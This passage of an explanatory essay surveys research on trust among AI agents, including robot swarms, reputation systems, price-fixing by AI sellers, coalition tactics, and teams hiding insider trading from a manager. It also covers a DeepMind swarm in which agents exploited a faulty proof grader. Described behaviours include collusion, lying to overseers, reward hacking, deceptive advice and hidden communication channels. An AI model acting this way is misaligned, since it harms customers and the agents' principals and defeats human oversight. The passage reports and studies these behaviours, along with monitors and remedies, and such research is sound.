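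Zakir and colleagues replaced the public threshold with a vote. Each robot uses its own method to list suspects, which makes it harder for others to stay just below the limit. The swarm expels any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. New robots can vote only after contributing a minimum number of valid estimates. When this minimum was ten instead of one, the swarm expelled fewer honest robots and caught Byzantine ones about as often or more often.

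The results were weaker against robots that told only small lies. In a test that started with such robots already in the swarm, they still made up around a third of it. To measure detection separately, the researchers stopped adding Byzantine robots for the last 15 minutes of each run, so a swarm under constant attack might do worse.

### New names, copies and resets

Probation also addresses a weakness of any reputation system that is open to newcomers. If a new name starts at 0.5, an agent whose score has fallen to 0.3 does better to come back under another name. Starting everyone near zero removes this advantage, but honest newcomers then have to work their way up. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick argued in 2001 that some disadvantage to newcomers is unavoidable when anyone can easily take a new name. One agent can also use several names at once to outvote the others. In the swarm, the number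 of new robots depended on how many the swarm had removed, which slowed down anyone trying to flood it, but a group that needs to grow quickly can't rely on that.

AI agents make the problem worse because a name may not refer to the same agent for long. G's owner can switch it to another model, change its instructions or erase its memory, and G will keep its score. The owner can also copy G a hundred times. If the copies inherit the score, each has a chance to use G's honest record to get one large lie believed. Copies that start without a score avoid this, but each finishes its task and stops before the group learns much about it.

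When agents are copies of one model, their shared record is less useful for deterring false reports than for predicting behaviour. A thousand copies with the same instructions leave a much longer record than one agent could, and that record may predict the next copy's behaviour quite well. But a copy that will soon be shut down has little reason to protect the record. The owner has more reason, because a bad record would hurt the reputation of its future agents. A group could therefore attach the record and the deposit to the owner, but it would need more than a signing key to identify the owner, because an owner can create a new key in seconds.

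## Can a group police itself when false reporters act together?

So far, most of the false reporters have acted alone. Suppose instead that E, F and G agree on what to report. The seven agents vote on whether the backup link works, and each honest agent is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. If E, F and G each answered at random, the majority would be wrong about 6 percent of the time. If all three give the same wrong answer, the majority is wrong whenever at least one of the four honest agents is also wrong, which happens 34 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁴).

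Dropping extreme values has the same problem. Suppose the honest agents read loads of 58, 59, 60 and 61 percent, and each drops up to two of the most extreme values on either side of its own. If one liar reports 0 and the other two report 100, the agent at 60 drops all three and stays at 60. If all three report 0, it can drop only two of them, and its figure falls to 44. The proof by LeBlanc and colleagues holds even when liars coordinate, but only up to the number of liars the designer planned for. A designer who expects agents to lie separately will probably set that number too low.

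Comparing agents with their peers can even reward collusion. Under peer prediction, agents that copy the same broken dashboard can earn more than honest observers, and E and F could likewise earn more by agreeing in advance on a random series of answers. They could also confirm each other's reports to build their reputations, or agree to keep their bids low in an auction.

### Sellers that stop competing

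Anthropic tested whether agents would start colluding on their own. In several experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product, and each had to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, one agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

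Economists have long known that sellers can keep prices high without talking. Suppose *n* sellers charge the same high price and share a profit of *P* per round. A seller that undercuts the others takes all of *P* once, but then a price war leaves everyone with nothing. If the chance of another round is always *d*, a seller does better to keep the price high when

(*P*/*n*) / (1 − *d*) ≥ *P*, or *d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

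The chance of another round must be at least 67 percent with three sellers and at least 87.5 percent with eight. This assumes that the other sellers notice the undercutting. George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret price cuts are a cartel's main problem, and a public list makes them impossible.

Matching prices don't prove collusion, though. Competing sellers with the same costs should also end up charging the same price, close to 10, and copies of one model may choose the same price because they reason alike. Anthropic doesn't report the matching prices or the number of runs, so the explicit agreements are better evidence of collusion than the matching prices are.

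Training can also encourage cartels. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation describes how Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels and refused refunds in a simulated market called Vending Bench Arena. Anthropic attributed this to training in business and in resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training. Teaching agents to protect themselves from liars may therefore make them worse partners for honest agents.

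### Two agents with a private channel

The sellers were supposed to compete. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, studied groups that were supposed to cooperate, on tasks such as dividing software work or scheduling hospital patients. They looked for collusion between some of the agents in three ways:

- The group's loss is how far its total reward fell short of the best plan, on a scale from 0 to 1.
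- The coalition's advantage compares how much its members and the other agents missed out on. If the others could each have earned 6 more points by choosing differently, and the members only 2 more, the advantage is 4.
- A language model read the messages and rated the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.

They first gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that they use it against the others. Across 19 models, the average message rating rose by 0.51 points. The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the margin of error was −0.52 to 1.19, so the pair may have gained nothing. The pair gained in 11 of the 19 models, about as many as expected by chance.

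Much of the private talk may have been ordinary teamwork. One agent told its partner which task it was taking and added, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!" On one of the rating scales, mild coordination that could be normal cooperation scores 2 points, so an average rise of half a point doesn't necessarily mean the agents were plotting. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having another channel.

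With one model, GPT-4.1 mini, the private channel did raise the pair's advantage, by 2.18 points over 50 paired runs. But the researchers chose that model for the larger test because its result had already stood out, which makes an overestimate more likely.

### What a coalition costs the group

When the researchers told the two agents to maximise their joint reward, the pair's advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models. Whether this harms the group depends on what the coalition's members control. In the hospital task, one agent distributed supplies to all departments, and the figures compare the group's loss when a coalition included that agent with its loss when the coalition consisted only of departments.

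| The coalition's instructions | With the supplies agent | Departments only |
|---|---|---|
| Gain without visibly harming the group | 0.04–0.09 | close to normal |
| Gain, whatever happens to the group | 0.04–0.09 | 0.07–0.19 |
| Harm the group, even at its own expense | 0.16–0.30 | 0.07–0.20 |

Without a coalition, the loss was also between 0.04 and 0.09. A coalition with the supplies agent could therefore usually favour itself without lowering the total. A supervisor who watched only the hospital's overall performance would have missed this favouritism, just as nobody could tell from the drone team's score that one drone was lying about the map.

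When agents had instructions to collude, the rating of how collusive their messages looked rose by at least one point in 15 of the 19 models. But models whose messages looked more collusive didn't gain more. The correlation was −0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero with 19 models. Agents running on Kimi K2, for example, planned to collude but then passed over better options that were still available, even when they could choose first. The correlation compares models, so message logs may still help in judging a single run.

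It's less clear which tactics work. Nakamura and colleagues had coalitions try to persuade the others by giving bad advice in a helpful tone, claiming authority or offering favours. They call the bad advice the most consistently effective tactic, but in their detailed results it improved the coalition's outcome in five of nine combinations of model and network, and claiming authority also did so in five. Two tactics sometimes backfired badly because both coalition members went for the same task.

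Liars misled honest agents more reliably when they all told the same lie. In a meeting-scheduling test, several agents claimed that the same colleague was away for the week. The more agents said this, the more the honest agents believed it, although the overall result suffered less than their beliefs did. When each liar made a claim about a different colleague, the honest agents often rejected the claims in networks where they could easily check with others. The honest agents seem to have treated repetition as confirmation, which is reasonable only if the senders are independent.

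The researchers tried two remedies. In one, a monitor read the private channel and posted any coalition plans on the public board. This cut the coalition's advantage from 3.80 to 0.42 over 40 paired runs. The monitor needed access to the channel, and it was told to flag any private agreement about who does what, so it would also expose harmless cooperation. In the other, all agents could see an unalterable record of the colleague's real availability, and acceptance of the false claim fell from 8 of 40 cases to none.

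### Teams that deceive their manager

A whole team can also collude against the person it reports to. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated investment firm. An insider told the agents that two companies were about to merge, and trading on that information would be illegal. Nobody told the agents to trade or hide anything. After a trade, they had to explain it to their manager, who then asked directly whether they had known about the merger.

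In one version, a single agent did everything. In the other, one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and a third made the decision and wrote the report. Across seven open models, single agents made the illegal trade in 35 percent of runs and teams in 68 percent. Single agents made the trade, lied in the report and kept lying to the manager in 31 percent of runs, while teams did so in 62 percent.

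Working in a team mainly affected the trade. Once they had traded, single agents and teams were equally likely to write a deceptive report (91 percent), and nearly all of those that did then stuck to the lie (96.5 percent of single agents and 99.8 percent of teams).

Onyame and colleagues also found shared cover stories in the teams' messages. But a team's last agent received a recommendation that an agent working alone would have had to come up with itself. It may have deferred to the other agents or treated the decision as less its own responsibility, without any joint plan to deceive. Replacing the first two agents with fixed messages, some advising against the trade, would help show how much the last agent simply follows advice.

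In most of these tests, the teams passed their work down a chain. Onyame and colleagues compared this with a shared discussion using one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, under two kinds of pressure. When the firm's survival was at stake, teams working in a chain kept up the deception in 85 percent of runs, and teams in a shared discussion did so in 78 percent. Both rates were higher than for a single agent, so the form of communication seems to have mattered less than being in a team. Results from one small model don't show whether open discussion helps in general.

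Their remedy is a form of honesty training that contains no examples about trading:

1. A small model learns from general examples of honest answers, including admissions of earlier dishonesty.
2. The model they want to correct, usually a larger one, learns from the same kind of examples.
3. That model then writes its own answers to further questions. At each word, training moves its probabilities towards those of the small honest model.

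The figures show how often the agents traded, lied and then kept lying, averaged over all models and conditions.

| Training | Single agents | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 62% |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 16% | 30% |
| All three steps | 6% | 15% |

The training barely affected general ability. The largest loss on any of three standard tests was 3.2 percentage points. It worked less well under severe pressure, where teams kept up the deception in 28 percent of runs after all three steps. The third step may have done harm in one case. When chains running on the small Llama faced a high risk of detection, their rate of illegal trades rose from 15 to 20 percent after that step, although the difference could be due to chance.

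In these tests, all the agents on a team had the same training. If the seven agents on the cluster belong to different owners, A's owner can train A to be honest but can't make G's owner train G that way.

### A hundred mathematicians and a faulty grader

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, published in September 2026, describes a group of AI agents that Google DeepMind observed splitting over cheating. The researchers asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical statements, ranging from simple problems to open conjectures. According to Clark, in *Import AI 472*, the agents could use a public message board, private messages and a shared library. The library automatically published every proof that the grading program accepted.

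The agents' instructions prohibited cheating and warned that the system would detect any attempt and reject the proof "with zero credit". According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, only the grader enforced the ban.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents genuinely solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw that let it change what a statement meant without the grader noticing, so an easy proof could pass for a hard one. Over the next 27 minutes, the group "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

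No conspiracy was necessary for the method to spread. The library published the false proofs along with the real ones, and agents that came looking for good techniques learned to cheat. Some later passed the method on in messages. All the agents ran on the same model, but they responded differently:

- 9 used the flaw and ignored the rules.
- 5 refused at first and then used it too.
- 24 refused and tried to stop the others.
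- 62 never noticed, because the problems ran out too quickly.

The five that changed their minds did so for practical reasons. They saw the library fill up with false proofs that nobody punished, and one concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Each problem also closed permanently once an agent submitted an accepted proof. An agent working on an honest proof could therefore lose all its work to a false one that took a fraction of the effort, and one of the five wrote, "I need to accelerate my cheating speed now!"

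Even a credible threat of rejection might not have deterred the agents. An agent that can't solve a problem honestly gets no credit for it anyway, so it would lose only the effort of trying if it cheated and was rejected. To deter it, the organisers would have needed to take away something it had already earned, such as credit for earlier proofs.

### What the whistleblowers tried

The 24 agents that objected used almost every means they had. An agent called prover-beta audited the library, privately warned three others that "we have been swindled", and filed reports demanding that the organisers disqualify the cheaters. It then announced in its research journal that it would prove nothing more until the organisers restored integrity. Another agent, prover-rho, confirmed the flaw in its own test but didn't exploit it. It posted a public warning, reported the flaw and quit. Several agents,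 including at least two that had cheated, proposed repairs to the grader.

None of this stopped the cheating. The agents sent their complaints to a feedback channel they believed led to the organisers, but nobody read it until the run ended. As Clark explains, the agents also had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise its author.

An agent called prover-phi asked the organisers to cancel the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems. It suspected that the exercise was a test of whether agents would cheat. The Next Web writes that the agent guessed correctly, but also reports that the researchers only meant to study collaboration. The suspicion matters whether or not it was correct, because some agents may object to cheating more readily when they think someone is watching.

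The public warnings may also have helped the cheaters. Prover-rho's post named the method, so an agent that hadn't found the flaw could have learned about it from the post. A private report to someone able to stop the grader would have avoided this, but the agents had nobody to send it to.

### Would open channels and sanctions have helped?

The DeepMind researchers argue against restricting communication because, as The Indian Express reports, they think agents without legitimate channels will create hidden ones. They recommend channels that agents will want to use and people can monitor. They also propose rules that the agents help to make and graduated sanctions, which start small and increase with repeated offences. They don't think repairing the grader is enough, because agents may find new flaws faster than people can fix them.

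An incident in July 2026 gives some support to the worry about hidden channels. OpenAI agents coordinated an attack through an unsanctioned message board, and as of late August, Anderson knew of no evidence that any of them had tried to report or stop it.

The DeepMind case shows that open channels can help agents discover fraud, but not that they reduce it. Prover-beta found the false proofs through the library, but other agents learned from it how to produce them. Comparison runs without the library would show which effect was larger. According to The Next Web, the behaviour recurred in other runs, but the counts and times come from a single run. The evidence for sanctions is even weaker. The agents had no power to punish, so the experiment couldn't test how they would have used it.

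The effect of such a power would depend on how many agents it took to use it. If removing a proof had required the votes of half the group, the whistleblowers would have lost, because only 38 of the 100 agents knew about the flaw. If any three agents could have suspended a proof until someone checked it, the 24 whistleblowers would have been more than enough, but the 14 cheaters could also have suspended honest proofs. Ye and Steinhardt's experiments with false accusations suggest that such a rule would also need a penalty for wrong complaints.

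A simpler change might have slowed the spread. The library could have marked each new proof as unconfirmed, and kept the problem open, until another randomly chosen agent had checked it. Honest agents would then have lost less by continuing. But the checks would have taken time, and a cheater could have approved another cheater's work.

### Policing among bees

Some animal groups have effective sanctions, such as worker policing in honeybees. Honeybee workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers usually find and eat these eggs but leave most of the queen's eggs alone.

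In 1988 Francis Ratnieks explained why a worker would bother. Its genetic relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/4. If the queen has mated with *k* males that father equal shares of the workers, its average relatedness to another worker's sons is

1/8 + 1/(4*k*)

A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.25, but its average relatedness to other workers' sons depends on how many males the queen mated with. With one father, it is 0.375, so workers should prefer each other's sons to the queen's. With two fathers, it is 0.25, and they should be indifferent. With ten, it falls to 0.15, and a worker passes on more of its genes by helping the queen's sons. Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males, so workers police because each gains from stopping the others from reproducing, not out of concern for the colony.

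Policing also discourages workers from trying to lay eggs. In 2006 Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp and found that fewer workers laid eggs in species with more effective policing.

The bees destroy the egg without having to find out who laid it. Removing a false proof and reopening the problem would similarly take away the cheater's gain and stop others from copying the method. But the bees have to be able to tell the eggs apart, which they probably do by smell. In a few known colonies, workers lay eggs that escape detection, and many of the males there are workers' sons.

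### Ostrom's rules for shared resources

The DeepMind researchers base their proposal on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she looked for what the long-lasting arrangements had in common. Members knew who was entitled to use the resource, could help change the rules, and had inexpensive ways to settle disputes. Monitors were users themselves or answered to the users, and penalties increased with the seriousness of the offense.

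A small first penalty can work because, if it is visible, it shows others that someone is checking. Ostrom argued that people will follow a rule if they believe that most others do. Keeping the penalty small also allows for honest mistakes and emergencies. The five agents that switched to cheating had instead seen others break a rule without consequences.

Someone must also have a reason to do the checking. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who caught people grazing too many cows could keep half of each fine. The DeepMind whistleblowers spent effort on audits that brought them no reward while others took the remaining problems. Agents that refuse to cheat may do some checking without a reward, as these did, but rewarding confirmed reports would make the checking depend less on their willingness to work without one.

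In 1992, Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested the combination of talk and punishment in laboratory experiments where people shared a resource that paid less if they overused it. Groups that could punish but not talk lost much of their gains to fines and fees. Groups that could talk and chose their own system of fines got close to the best possible result. A similar experiment with agents would vary talk and punishment separately, which the DeepMind case didn't do.

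Members of Ostrom's communities also knew their neighbours and expected to use the same canal for years. Agents may lack these advantages, because an agent may stop when its task ends or return under another name. Penalizing the agents' owners could partly make up for this.

More fundamentally, self-policing enforces whatever the members want. Anthropic's sellers could monitor each other through the public list and punish undercutting by cutting their own prices. They had many of the features Ostrom found in successful communities, but used them against their customers. A group can't be expected to stop an agreement that benefits all its members, so someone outside has to do it.

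One way to discourage collusion is to give members a reason to report each other. In 1993 the US Department of Justice made immunity automatic for the first company to report a cartel before an investigation began, and applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The operator of a market for agents could reward the first seller to reveal an agreement on prices. This wouldn't help against sellers that match prices only by watching the public price list, because they have no agreement to reveal. Hiding the list would make it harder for them to match prices, but customers need it to find the cheapest seller.
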